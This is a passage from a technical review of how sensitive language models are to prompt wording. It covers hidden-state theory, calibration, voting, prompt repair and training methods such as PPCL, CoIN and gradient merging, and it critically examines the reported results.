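Nikolaou and colleagues also made billions of comparisons in six models and found no two prompts with the same last hidden state. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the hidden states of all its tokens, so those states preserve the full wording.

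The theorem has exceptions, such as models that give two tokens the same starting vector or round numbers coarsely. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested rounding on Llama 3 and Qwen models. Prompts never shared a hidden state at full precision or with 8-bit numbers, but a few did with 4-bit numbers. Coarser rounding is not a promising way to make models robust, because it merges nearby vectors regardless of what the prompts mean.

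Consistent answers are still possible. The ticket sorter has only three labels, so enormous numbers of different hidden states must lead to the same label. The theorem rules out exactly equal hidden states as a goal for ordinary training. Exact equality requires an added step that discards the wording, such as converting prompts to a canonical form.

### How close is close enough?

Nearly equal hidden states give the same answer if the answer margin is large enough. Let M(x) be the score of label A minus the score of label B. Suppose that M never changes by more than L for each unit of distance between hidden states. (Mathematicians call L a Lipschitz constant.) Then

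|M(x) − M(x′)| ≤ L × ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ Lε.

If A leads by more than Lε under x, it must also lead under x′. With more than two labels, A must lead every other label by more than Lε under x.

If L is 2 and ε is 0.1, the lead can change by at most 0.2, so a lead of 3 is safe. In the example with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, the lead is ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04, so only an ε below 0.02 would guarantee the same answer. The condition is stricter than necessary, because a large change in some directions doesn't affect the answer. Distance alone is also a poor target. Dividing every hidden state by ten would make the distances ten times smaller, but if the next layer multiplied its inputs by ten to compensate, L would be ten times larger and the answers just as sensitive.

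Long answers are harder to keep unchanged, since each token has its own margin. In the Feynman experiment, the prompt was the same every time and the hidden states differed only through rounding, yet some of the texts diverged at the 103rd token. Training that brings the hidden states of equivalent prompts closer together is very unlikely to bring them that close. It could keep the facts and labels the same, but it can't guarantee identical paragraphs.

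Satisfying the bound also doesn't make a model useful, because a model that gave all prompts the same hidden state would satisfy it with ε = 0 and give every customer the same label. Cheng and colleagues therefore penalise both shrinking and stretching the distances between inputs. For a pair of inputs, they divide the distance between the last-layer representations by the distance between the first-layer ones and call the ratio γ. Their score for an input averages γ³ + 1/γ³ over its neighbours. The score is 2 when the model preserves distances and 8.125 when it doubles or halves them. This score has a weakness as a measure of prompt sensitivity because it doesn't account for which inputs are equivalent. A robust model should bring "analyze" and "examine" together, but the score would penalise it for doing so.

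Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, use a definition that requires paraphrases to have similar representations and inputs with different meanings to have dissimilar ones. They wrote 1,400 groups of sentences, each with one original, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. If the original is "What is the official language of France?", a paraphrase might ask which language holds official status there, and a sentence with a different meaning might ask about the currency. Within each group, they looked for directions along which the hidden states varied a lot when the meaning changed but little when only the wording did.

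They then replaced the part of a hidden state that lay along these directions with the corresponding part from another sentence, and measured how far the probabilities of the next token moved. Zero on their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, means no change. Across nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, the results were:

| Source of the replacement | Change in the output |
|---|---|
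| A paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 |
| A sentence from the same group with a different meaning | 0.337–0.427 |
| A sentence from another group | 0.974–0.986 |

So these models have a component that stays nearly the same under paraphrase and matters to the output. But a developer can't just keep that component and delete the rest. Replacing the rest also changed the output, even when the replacement came from a paraphrase, so it probably carries some meaning too. Dasgupta and colleagues also found the directions separately for each group, so applying the method to a new customer message would first require a set of paraphrases of that message.

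### Training representations to stay close

A developer could instead train a model to represent equivalent prompts similarly. According to *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Sun and colleagues proposed aligning the internal representations of rephrased instructions with those of the originals in 2024. In *CDAE*, Heydari, Abbasi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to single sentences.

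They started from BERT, an older model that turns text into vectors but doesn't write answers, and left its parameters unchanged. On top of it they trained a small network that compresses BERT's 768 numbers for a sentence to 128, which they call the sentence's code. The training sentences came from SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Heydari and colleagues altered each sentence by replacing content words with synonyms, deleting them or masking them (putting a blank in their place). Training then had two aims:

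- *Contrast.* The code of an altered sentence should be more similar to the code of its own original than to those of other sentences in the same training batch. For sentence i, the loss is −ln [e^(s(i,i)/0.07) / Σ_j e^(s(i,j)/0.07)], where s(i, j) is the similarity between the code of original i and the code of altered sentence j. A matching term runs in the opposite direction.
- *Reconstruction.* A second small network should be able to rebuild BERT's vector for the original sentence from the code of the altered one. This discourages the codes from discarding too much.

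The test used 3,000 new sentences. The table shows the average cosine similarity between the original and altered codes (1 means the same direction), followed by how often the altered sentence's nearest match among the 3,000 originals was its own original.

| Content words altered | Synonyms | Masking | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.970; 99.8% | 0.944; 99.7% | 0.974; 99.7% |
| 50% | 0.916; 98.3% | 0.893; 96.8% | 0.861; 87.7% |
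| 90% | 0.848; 90.8% | 0.775; 65.9% | 0.729; 47.1% |

When 90% of the content words were altered, the next best model after CDAE found the right original for about 84% of sentences if the words were replaced with synonyms, 16% if they were masked and 13% if they were deleted. Light alterations left little room to improve on the three existing models. All the models matched nearly every sentence correctly when synonyms replaced up to 30% of the content words, and one existing model had slightly higher similarity than CDAE under light masking.

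CDAE's advantage is therefore largest where the altered sentence is least likely to be equivalent to the original. A sentence that has lost 90% of its content words no longer has the same meaning. Heydari and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe their test as one of stability rather than equivalence. High scores for light deletion are also easier to reach than they appear, because the method deletes each content word independently and can leave a sentence unchanged. At a 10% deletion rate, a sentence with five content words has a 59% chance of losing none.

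The test also shows little about whether the method separates sentences that look alike but need different answers. Finding the right original among 3,000 is easy if the others describe different things. SNLI labels some sentence pairs as contradictions, which could have been harder examples to keep apart, but Heydari and colleagues didn't use those labels. They also didn't test whether the more stable codes improve performance on any task. Even if the codes improved classification, the method might not help a model that writes text, because such a model uses the hidden states of all the prompt's tokens, while CDAE compresses a whole sentence into one vector.

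## Reducing sensitivity without retraining the model

The owner of an application can often make its answers depend less on wording without changing the model. Rewriting the prompt is the cheapest step. If that isn't enough, the owner can correct the model's answer probabilities, ask the question in several wordings, or repair the text before the model answers it. (Asking the model to reason first is also easy to try, but it only slightly reduced Claude Opus 4.5's losses in Brittlebench.)

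### Specifying the request more exactly

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for prompt wordings that give good answers and still do when rephrased. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding, creative writing and mathematics, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each: two paraphrases, two with irrelevant background, two in a different style, two with vaguer wording, and two with typos and messy spacing. Qwen-Plus answered all 132,000 prompts, and Grok 4 Fast scored the answers from 1 to 100.

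For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of the 11 scores. The line that best fitted the results was

mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × standard deviation

so instructions with higher scores tended to have more stable ones. The line accounted for 70% of the variance in the means, and they call the relationship a scaling law.

Much of the relationship between the mean and the standard deviation could be arithmetic. Both come from the same 11 scores, so a few bad answers lower the mean and raise the deviation. Suppose good answers score 93.6 and six of the 11 variants lose 20 points. The mean falls to 82.7 and the standard deviation rises to 10.0, which is almost exactly on the line. If the six variants lose 10 points instead, the result is also on the line. Instructions that lost different amounts in this way would produce the "law" whatever their wording. The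 upper limit of 100 isn't enough to explain the line, since 11 scores with a mean of 90 can still have a standard deviation of 28.

The link also looks weaker when the instructions are split at the medians. If means and deviations were unrelated, half of the instructions with above-median means would have below-median deviations. The actual share was about 54% (3,247 of roughly 6,000), so a minority of instructions with very low, scattered scores may account for much of the fit. The scoring method probably inflated the deviations too, because the judge was given all 11 answers together and told to give different scores even to answers that differed only subtly.

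Xie and colleagues credit two kinds of wording, which were unusually common in the instructions with high, stable scores:

- *Domain terms.* "Validate function parameters" leaves less open than "check the inputs".
- *Explicit directions.* "Compare and contrast", with a request for bullet points, settles the form of the answer better than "tell me about".

They then had a program add such wording to prompts for six kinds of task, with 2,000 samples for each. The table shows the judge's scores.

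| Task | Mean score: before → after | Standard deviation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Code writing | 77.17 → 83.22 | 12.96 → 7.73 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.50 → 80.32 | 14.15 → 9.53 |
| Format conversion | 80.76 → 84.65 | 11.82 → 8.41 |
| Mathematics | 75.70 → 78.48 | 13.08 → 10.09 |
| Health | 83.49 → 81.47 | 8.71 → 4.33 |
| Creative writing | 78.85 → 72.55 | 9.13 → 4.28 |

Xie and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of Rouge-L for code from 3.24 to 1.92, a fall of 40.7%. They report this as a reduction in variance, but the variance fell by 65%.

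For health and creative writing, the deviations halved while the means fell, so high scores can't explain those results. But the added wording may have narrowed the task. In one example, a request for a Python function to sort a list became a request that named QuickSort, a particular algorithm. Answers to the narrower request will be more alike, but a user who wanted Python's built-in sort gets something else. The owner should add only details that the application requires.

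Models follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them, even if all are genuine. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested 60 requirements for trip advice, product descriptions and explanations of code. Models followed 98.7% of requirements when each prompt contained only one. When a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o followed 85.0% and Llama 3.3 70B followed 79.7%. Omitting requirements also makes results less reliable. Models met unstated requirements almost every time in 41.1% of cases, but their success rate varied more than twice as much between prompts as it did for stated requirements. Large drops in that rate after a model update were also nearly twice as common for unstated requirements. The prompt's owner should therefore state what the model tends to miss, and check after each addition that it still follows the earlier instructions.

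### Correcting biased answer probabilities

A prompt template can bias a model towards one label regardless of the input. Calibration measures this bias and removes it, which requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to the labels.

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found three such biases in GPT-3. It favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt's examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training data. Reordering four examples could change its accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 93%. Their remedy, contextual calibration, works as follows:

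1. Put "N/A" where the review would go. With one of their prompts, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% and "Negative" 38.2%, although "N/A" expresses no opinion.
2. Run a real review with the same prompt. Suppose "Positive" gets 55% and "Negative" 45%.
3. Divide each probability by the one for "N/A". This gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative".
4. Choose the larger result, which is "Negative".

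The two results are 43% and 57% after rescaling to add up to 100%. Suppose a second template has no bias and gives the same review 43% and 57% directly. Calibration has then removed the disagreement between the two templates. In tests on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and reduced the variation between prompts. The method needs one extra call per template, or three in Zhao and colleagues' version, which averages over three empty inputs.

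"N/A" isn't always neutral, though. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, point out that if a task compares two texts, putting "N/A" in both places makes them match, which pushes the model towards answering that one follows from the other. Their method estimates the bias from M real inputs instead. For input x, it chooses the label y with the highest value of

ln P(y | x) − (1/M) Σ_i ln P(y | x_i)

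Batch calibration needs no extra calls, because the model has to answer the inputs in the batch anyway. But it works badly when some labels are much more common than others. Suppose most customer messages really are about order tracking, and that label's log-probability leads by 2 on average. Batch calibration would then give a different label to any message on which "order tracking" leads by only 1, even if that label was correct.

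*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on 52 tasks, using eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters. Batch calibration raised average accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the spread on six. But it degraded more than any other method when one label made up 90% of the examples. An owner can check for this problem by comparing how often each label appears after calibration with how often clerks assign it.

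A simpler way to use probabilities is to pick the most probable label instead of letting the model write one. In the same study, this reduced the variation between formats for all eight models. For Gemma 2 9B, the standard deviation fell from 16 points to 1.5. Part of the gain probably came from avoiding replies that the scoring program couldn't read, but the ticket sorter would benefit from that too.

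Multiple-choice prompts can also bias a model towards options in certain positions. Suppose a model gives "refund" a probability of 60% when it is listed first and 44% when it is listed second. Averaging over both orders gives 52% and removes the effect of order. Four options have 24 possible orders, so averaging over all of them requires running the model 24 times per question. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Zheng and colleagues that uses reordered options to estimate the position bias and then corrects for it.

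Calibration dates from when many researchers used minimal prompts, and few-shot examples now provide much of the same benefit. Pecher and colleagues found that with two examples per label, Llama 3.1 8B scored between 1.5 points lower and 8 points higher than with calibration, depending on the dataset. Combining the two added little. Few-shot examples are the better first option in most cases because, unlike calibration, they don't require access to the model's output probabilities.

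Probabilities can still help an owner choose a template without labelled messages. The correlation between a prompt's accuracy and the average probability the model gave to the permitted labels was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.34 for Llama 2 13B, so this works better for some models than for others.

### Combining the answers to several variants

An owner who can see only text can ask each question in several wordings and take the most common answer. Suppose there are two labels, and five variants of the template each label 70% of messages correctly, with independent errors. The majority is correct if at least three variants are:

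10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 83.7%

Real errors are rarely independent, because the same model answers every variant and some messages are hard to label however the prompt is worded. This reduces the gain from voting, which would be zero if the variants always agreed. Suppose all five variants fail on the same 20% of messages, and each labels 87.5% of the remaining messages correctly, with independent errors. Each variant still scores 70%, but the majority is right only 78.7% of the time.

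Voting also makes the labels for some messages more stable but less accurate. If only 30% of wordings lead to the correct label for a message, a vote across five wordings is correct 16% of the time.

Seleznyov and colleagues tested majority voting across formats on ten tasks. The average spread fell from 3.2 to 1.8 points for GPT-4.1 and from 4.5 to 2.8 for DeepSeek V3. Accuracy rose by only 0.1 points for each model, which suggests the formats mostly shared their errors. For the eight smaller models, the researchers averaged probabilities instead of counting votes. This significantly reduced the spread for four of them but lowered accuracy, because one bad format could drag down the average.

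Prompt templates that vary more may produce fewer errors in common. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025), for example, uses eight templates that differ in the role they assign to the model, how they phrase the question and what they specify about the output.

Five variants cost about five times as much as one, but the owner can save calls by running them one at a time and stopping when a label has three votes. Stopping early never changes the result, and in the example with independent errors it reduces the average to 3.9 calls. If nearly all votes are unanimous, the extra calls rarely change the label.

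### Repairing the text

If typing errors change the answers, the owner can have a model correct the errors in each prompt first. Equivalent prompts may still differ after correction, unlike prompts converted to a canonical form.

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* compares repair with other methods on Llama 3 8B and Flan-T5 Large. The models judged grammar, sentiment, and whether a sentence answers a question. A search program changed characters or replaced words in the instructions, choosing the changes that lowered accuracy most, so ordinary mistakes would probably do less harm. The table shows the share of the original accuracy that the models lost.

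| Method | Loss from character changes | Loss from word changes | Average reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 7.7% | 17.4% | |
| Ask the model to restore the instruction | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
| Repeat the restoration, up to five times | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Vote over several restored versions | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Replace words to make the text more predictable | 11.0% | 18.2% | None (loss grew by 16.3%) |

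Asking the model once to repair the prompt removed about four-fifths of the loss from character changes but only a quarter of the loss from word changes. Word changes are harder to repair because a correctly spelled wrong word may not show which word the writer meant, as a misspelling usually does. Training a separate model to do the repairs worked better, reducing the loss by 59.2% on average. A fixed template needs repairing only once, and its owner could proofread it instead, but each customer message needs its own repair call.

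Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Prompting*, repaired the questions themselves, in two stages:

1. *Error correction.* GPT-4o receives pairs of damaged and clean questions and writes an instruction for correcting that kind of damage. A model then follows the instruction to rewrite each new question.
2. *Guidance.* GPT-4o uses corrected questions and their answers to write a second instruction, which tells the answering model how to approach the task.

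The table compares a plain prompt with the two-stage method. The figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are averages over six arithmetic datasets. The last column is the average for GPT-4o, o1-mini and o3-mini on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems.

| Damage | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | Three newer models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled or wrong characters | 77.5 → 82.2 | 81.50 → 82.81 |
| Look-alike symbols | 76.0 → 82.3 | 80.71 → 82.68 |
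| Words out of order | 78.4 → 80.2 | 80.58 → 84.38 |
| Words that sound the same | 72.2 → 81.7 | 81.89 → 84.25 |
| Irrelevant information | 58.9 → 74.0 | 77.43 → 79.92 |

For irrelevant information, Mu and colleagues report a gain of 16.1 points over the average of four other methods. The gain over the plain prompt is 15.1 points. The newer models gained much less, between 1.3 and 3.8 points, on a test of only 254 questions.

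Correction accounted for most of the improvement on prompts with scrambled characters. On a set of simple equation problems, it raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 89.2% to 94.7%, and guidance added another 0.6 points. Asking the model to correct and solve the problem in a single call reduced accuracy to 83.7%. An ordinary spellchecker reduced it to 86.4%, probably because it corrects each word without considering the context.

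The whole method used between 1.74 and 3 times as many tokens as the plain prompt. In the test with scrambled characters, writing the two instructions took nearly half of the method's tokens. They would be written only once per model, so later use would take closer to 1.3 times as many tokens as the plain prompt.

Mu and colleagues wrote a separate correction instruction for each kind of damage, but nobody labels the errors in a customer's message, so it is hard to know which instruction to use in practice. The instruction for irrelevant information is also risky because it tells the model to remove extraneous details, which in a medical question might include a baby's age. The owner should run the repair step on clean messages too and read any whose answers change.

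### Searching for a robust template

Automated prompt search tries many templates and keeps the one that scores best. To find a robust template, the search must also score each one on altered inputs. Suppose template A labels 90% of clean messages and 80% of misspelled ones correctly, while template B labels 88% and 86% correctly. A search that uses only clean messages picks A, while one that averages the two scores picks B. Testing 20 templates on 200 messages, each in five versions, takes 20,000 calls, but the chosen template needs no extra calls afterwards. A much lower score on new messages would mean that the search had fitted the template to the messages used in the search.

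Yang and colleagues tried two standard prompt-search tools on Llama 3.3 70B and found small gains on two kinds of task but a slight loss on trip advice. When they gave one of the tools a separate check for each requirement, it improved results by 5.8% on average. Searching over which requirements to state improved results by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%.

*A framework for prompt optimization and translation across foundation models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt search that penalises unstable output and requires output that other software can read. On 128,000 labelled examples, its prompts matched those written by human experts, with 97% less manual iteration. The penalty covers variation between sampled runs, so anyone concerned about rewording would have to add prompt variants to the search. When the researchers moved prompts to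 a new model, instructions about the meaning of the task transferred reliably, but those about output format needed adapting.

### Comparing the options

Whichever method the owner chooses, a new model calls for a fresh test on labelled messages. The last column lists the additional work.

| Option | Access needed | Extra calls | What it mainly reduces | What to redo for a new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
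| Clearer instructions and few-shot examples | Text | None, but longer prompts | Spread and format failures | Check which requirements the model meets unprompted |
| Contextual calibration | Label probabilities | One to three per template | Spread | Measure the bias again |
| Batch calibration | Label probabilities | None | Spread, if labels are about equally common | Estimate the bias from new outputs |
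| Averaging over option orders | Option probabilities | One per message for each added order | Per-question variance from option order | Check whether the position bias remains |
| Vote over five variants | Text | Up to four per message | Spread and per-question variance | Check how often the variants share errors |
| Repairing the template | Text | One to five per template | Spread caused by errors in the template | Usually nothing |
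| Repairing each message | Text | One per message | Per-question variance caused by typing errors | Rewrite the guidance, and the correction instruction if the repair model changes |
| Robust prompt search | Text and labelled messages | Thousands during the search, none afterwards | Spread, and format failures if the search checks for them | Search again, starting with the format instructions |

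## Training models to answer equivalent prompts alike

Training can make the model itself less sensitive to wording, which was the aim of the Amazon call. In ordinary instruction tuning, the model receives a prompt x and the correct answer, whose tokens are y₁ to y_L. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the answer loss:

answer loss = −(1/L) Σ_t ln P(y_t | x, y₁ … y_(t−1))

The loss is small when the model gives every correct token a high probability. It doesn't depend on how the model responds to other wordings of the prompt x. To make training account for those responses, a developer can train on many wordings, add a term to the loss that penalises differences between the model's responses to them, or change how training combines the updates computed from each wording.

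### Training on many templates

The simplest method is to present the task in many templates. Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *PAFT*, did this for one task at a time:

1. They had ten language models write about 450 templates for the task, and kept 50 of them for testing.
2. Training picks one of the other 400 at random and uses it for K steps.
3. It then picks another template at random, and continues in this way until the end.

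Each example appears in only one template per pass through the data, so the method takes no more training steps than training with a single template.

Wei and colleagues applied it to Llama 3 8B on five tests of common sense and reading comprehension. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. With K = 4, average accuracy on the 50 unseen templates was 87.5%, and the standard deviation across templates was 1.3 points. Models trained on a human-designed prompt averaged 81.9%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. Ten good templates were usually enough for most of the benefit.

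Part of the gain may come from the format of the answers. The models trained on many templates wrote less and completed the tests in 1.0 hours on average instead of 4.8. If the scoring program had trouble with longer replies, shorter ones would have raised the score even if the models chose no better answers.

The test templates also came from the same pool as the training templates, and the task was the same. The result is therefore relevant to training a model for one known job, such as sorting tickets. It doesn't show that a general-purpose model would become more robust on tasks it wasn't trained on.

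### Penalising different output probabilities

Consistency training adds a penalty for treating two wordings differently. A well-known example is PPCL, from *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*. Yao Qiang developed it with six Amazon researchers during an internship there, and they published it in February 2024, while the Amazon call was open. It works as follows:

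1. Make an altered copy of a request that should still get the same answer.
2. Give the model both versions, each followed by the correct answer, and record the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens at each position in the answer.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of probabilities.
4. Update the model to reduce the total loss:

total loss = λ₁ × answer loss on the original + λ₂ × answer loss on the altered copy + λ₃ × divergence

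The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ set the importance of each term. Suppose there are two possible labels, and the correct one gets a probability of 90% after the original request and 50% after the altered one. The divergence is 0.10. It falls to zero whether both probabilities become 90% or both become 50%, so the two answer losses are needed to push the model towards the correct label.

The researchers trained LLaMA 7B to interpret requests to a voice assistant. Some altered copies replaced words with others that sound the same, as a speech recognition error might. For example, "give me more lite" became "give mi moore lite". Before PPCL, the model interpreted this as a search for an email contact called "mi moore". Afterwards, it correctly interpreted it as a request to turn up the lights.

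The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model lost when the researchers altered the requests.

| Training | Sound-alikes | Synonyms | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests only | 16.67% | 13.94% | 8.62% |
| With the divergence term | 15.74% | 12.11% | 7.79% |
| With altered requests | 8.95% | 5.59% | 5.92% |
| With both (PPCL) | 8.74% | 3.74% | 3.69% |

On average, PPCL recovered 59% of the lost accuracy. On a second task, picking out details such as the time of an alarm, it recovered 69% of the loss. Most of the improvement came from training on altered requests. The divergence term added almost nothing for sound-alikes but removed about a third of the remaining loss for synonyms and paraphrases. A model trained with the term did at least as well on this task as one trained without it on roughly ten times as many altered requests.

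The training and test requests came from the same dataset, and the researchers altered both in the same ways. As with PAFT, the experiment doesn't test whether consistency carries over to a new task.

### Pulling hidden states together

Contrastive training works on hidden states instead of output probabilities. It puts into practice the idea that equivalent prompts should have similar representations. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, call their version CoIN. For each training example, it needs a matching example, with the same input and answer but a reworded instruction, and some contrasting examples, with the same instruction but different inputs and answers. The loss is

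contrastive loss = −ln [e^(s⁺/0.05) / (e^(s⁺/0.05) + Σ e^(s⁻/0.05))]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the hidden states of the example and its match, s⁻ is the same measure for the example and a contrasting example, and the sum covers all the contrasting examples. With one contrasting example, the loss is 0.69 if both similarities are 0.8. If s⁺ rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.13.

CoIN adds this to the answer loss, with a weight of at most 1,000 that brings the two to a similar size. (The printed formula would make 1,000 the minimum, but the text describes it as an upper bound.) CoIN uses the hidden state of the last token after the model has received both the prompt and the correct answer.

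Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on 25 datasets and tested it on ten with new instructions. Their method, CoIN, raised accuracy by 1.5 to 4.4 points over ordinary training on the same data, with the largest gain when words in the instructions had been replaced. Consistency improved more on some tasks than others. The standard deviation across instructions fell from 9.2 to 3.9 points for judging grammar, but only from 3.7 to 3.5 for deciding whether one statement follows from another. The model had seen these tasks in training, so only the instructions were new.

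### Merging the gradients of different templates

Sadrieh's own methods, Prompt-TIES and Prompt-DARE, change how training combines the gradients from different templates. A parameter's gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as the parameter increases, so training lowers the parameter if its gradient is positive and raises it if the gradient is negative. When a batch (a group of prompts processed together) contains several templates, ordinary training averages their gradients.

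Suppose three templates give one parameter the gradients +3, +1 and −2. The average is 0.67, because the −2 cancels half of the other two. Prompt-TIES handles the conflict in three steps:

1. *Trim.* For each template, set the smallest 20% of its gradients to zero. Suppose all three gradients here are large enough to survive.
2. *Choose a sign.* Add the gradients. The sum is 3 + 1 − 2 = +2, so the sign is positive.
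3. *Average the gradients that have this sign.* The result is (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The −2 has no further effect.

The merged gradient is three times as large as the ordinary average. Its sign depends on the total size of the gradients in each direction, not on the number of templates. If the third gradient were −5, the sum would be −1 and the merged gradient would be −5, even though the gradients for the other two templates were positive.

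Instead of trimming, Prompt-DARE randomly drops each gradient with a probability of 20% and divides the others by 0.8, which keeps their expected size the same. If it dropped the +3 in the example, the other two would become +1.25 and −2.5, and the merged gradient would be −2.5. Both methods need more memory than ordinary training because they store a separate gradient for each template.

Sadrieh measured how often such conflicts occur in Llama 3.2 1B. For 57% of the parameters, the gradients from at least two templates had opposite signs, and averaging the gradients reduced their length by about a fifth. Conflicts were most common in the early layers, which are closest to the wording of the prompt.

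The 57% figure may overstate the problem. A parameter counts as conflicted even if one gradient is +3 and another is −0.001. The templates' gradients also pointed in broadly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54. Different examples in the same template would probably produce conflicting gradients too, but Sadrieh doesn't report how often, so it is unclear how much of the conflict comes from differences in wording.

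### A comparison on unseen tasks

Sadrieh's thesis, submitted in July 2026, compares these methods under the same conditions. The training data came from 48 datasets, covering tasks such as answering questions, summarising and judging sentiment. Sadrieh tested the models on other kinds of task, using the 11 datasets on which Sadrieh measured the interaction fraction. Starting from base models, Sadrieh trained every parameter of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B, but used LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

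Besides training on a single template, Sadrieh tried three ways of arranging multiple templates:

- *Shuffled.* Each batch is a random mix of examples and templates.
- *One template per batch.* All the examples in a batch use the same template, as in PAFT.
- *All templates in each batch.* Each example appears in every template within the same batch. PPCL and the gradient-merging methods also use this arrangement.

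The table gives the average Rouge-L score (out of 100) on the test datasets, followed by the per-question variance on solvable questions. Higher scores and lower variances are better.

| Training method | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 0.6B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single template (the first in each dataset) | 48.1; 0.149 | 63.8; 0.036 | 52.1; 0.133 | 58.5; 0.033 |
| Shuffled | 52.2; 0.114 | 65.8; 0.031 | 54.8; 0.124 | 59.9; 0.033 |
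| One template per batch | 54.0; 0.115 | 64.9; 0.029 | 53.9; 0.124 | 58.0; 0.033 |
| All templates in each batch | 50.4; 0.119 | 64.0; 0.034 | 54.7; 0.111 | 56.1; 0.034 |
| PPCL | 52.1; 0.124 | 65.5; 0.022 | 51.1; 0.143 | 56.9; 0.036 |
| CoIN | 51.0; 0.119 | 64.3; 0.035 | 54.5; 0.130 | 59.4; 0.030 |
| Prompt-TIES | 50.0; 0.067 | 64.3; 0.026 | 54.1; 0.056 | 55.0; 0.034 |
| Prompt-DARE | 48.1; 0.063 | 63.7; 0.029 | 54.0; 0.056 | 54.6; 0.033 |

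Shuffling gave the best average score on three of the four models, although its lead was sometimes tiny. It is the sensible default because it needs no extra loss term or special batches. PPCL had the lowest variance on Llama 8B and the best score with the worst template, but did worse than the single template on both Qwen models. Sadrieh tuned the weight of PPCL's divergence term only on Llama 1B, so better tuning might have improved its results.

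#### How much did gradient merging help?

On the two small models, gradient merging cut the variance roughly in half. Compared with shuffling, Qwen 0.6B lost less than a point of average score, while Llama 1B lost 2.2 points with Prompt-TIES and 4.1 points with Prompt-DARE.

The size of this improvement depends heavily on the scoring. Sadrieh counted a question as solvable if the answer from at least one template had a Rouge-L score of 0.375, which is possible when an answer merely shares some words with the correct one. The thesis also gives results for a stricter threshold and for ranking the candidate answers by likelihood. The next table shows how much Prompt-TIES reduced the variance compared with ordinary averaging over the same kind of batch.

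| Scoring | Llama 1B | Qwen 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Rouge-L, solvable if any template scores at least 0.375 | 44% | 50% |
| Rouge-L, solvable only if a template scores 1 | 25% | 35% |
| Ranking the candidate answers | 11% | 2% |

Prompt-TIES therefore made the written answers more stable, but had much less effect on which candidate the model gave the highest probability. On Llama 1B, the variance under ranking was still 0.151 after merging, so there was plenty of room for improvement. The ticket sorter's owner would benefit if the software uses the model's written answer, but probably not if it selects the most probable label.

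Merged models also did poorly with bad templates. On Llama 1B, the average score with each dataset's worst template was 30.4 for Prompt-TIES and 33.1 for Prompt-DARE, compared with 36.9 for training with one template per batch and 38.4 for CoIN.

The advantage disappeared on the 8B models. PPCL had lower variance on Llama 8B, and merging made almost no difference on Qwen 8B. Sadrieh attributes this to LoRA, citing evidence that separately trained LoRA updates don't share a coordinate system and so don't combine well. That explanation is doubtful, because all the templates' gradients come from the same model at the same moment and refer to the same parameters. The larger models also had much less variance to remove, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of LoRA from that of model size. Training a small model with LoRA would help separate them with little compute.

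The Qwen 8B results need particular caution. Sadrieh trained the output layer of Llama 8B but not that of Qwen 8B, and suspects this explains several odd results. For example, training Qwen 8B on a different single template changed its average score by 8.4 points.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Training on multiple templates helped much more on tasks the model had trained on than on unseen tasks. Shuffling lowered Llama 8B's variance by 75% compared with training on a single template when the test used new examples from the training datasets and templates the model had already seen. On unseen tasks, the reduction was only 14%. This probably explains why PAFT's results look so much better than Sadrieh's, since Wei and colleagues tested each model on the task it had trained on.

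The number of training templates mattered more than the choice of template. On Qwen 0.6B, going from one template to two, three and about five lowered the variance on unseen tasks from 0.133 to 0.130, 0.125 and 0.124. Sadrieh also trained some models on only the template that had scored best for each dataset in an earlier run, and others on only the template that had scored worst. Qwen 0.6B did slightly better with the "worst" templates. Llama 1B did better with a randomly chosen template than with either, and no single template matched shuffling.

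Every run made one pass through the data, with each example appearing once in every template, so runs with more templates took more training steps. Some of their advantage could come from this extra training. However, Sadrieh reports that longer training brought no gains in early tests, and PAFT improved results without extra steps, so the varied wording probably accounts for much of the benefit.

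Besides using small models, the comparison used mostly short test answers and prompt variants that differed only in their templates, so the results provide little evidence about long replies or typing errors. Sadrieh also didn't tune the learning rate for gradient merging, which may have put that method at a disadvantage.

### Why closer representations did not make answers more stable

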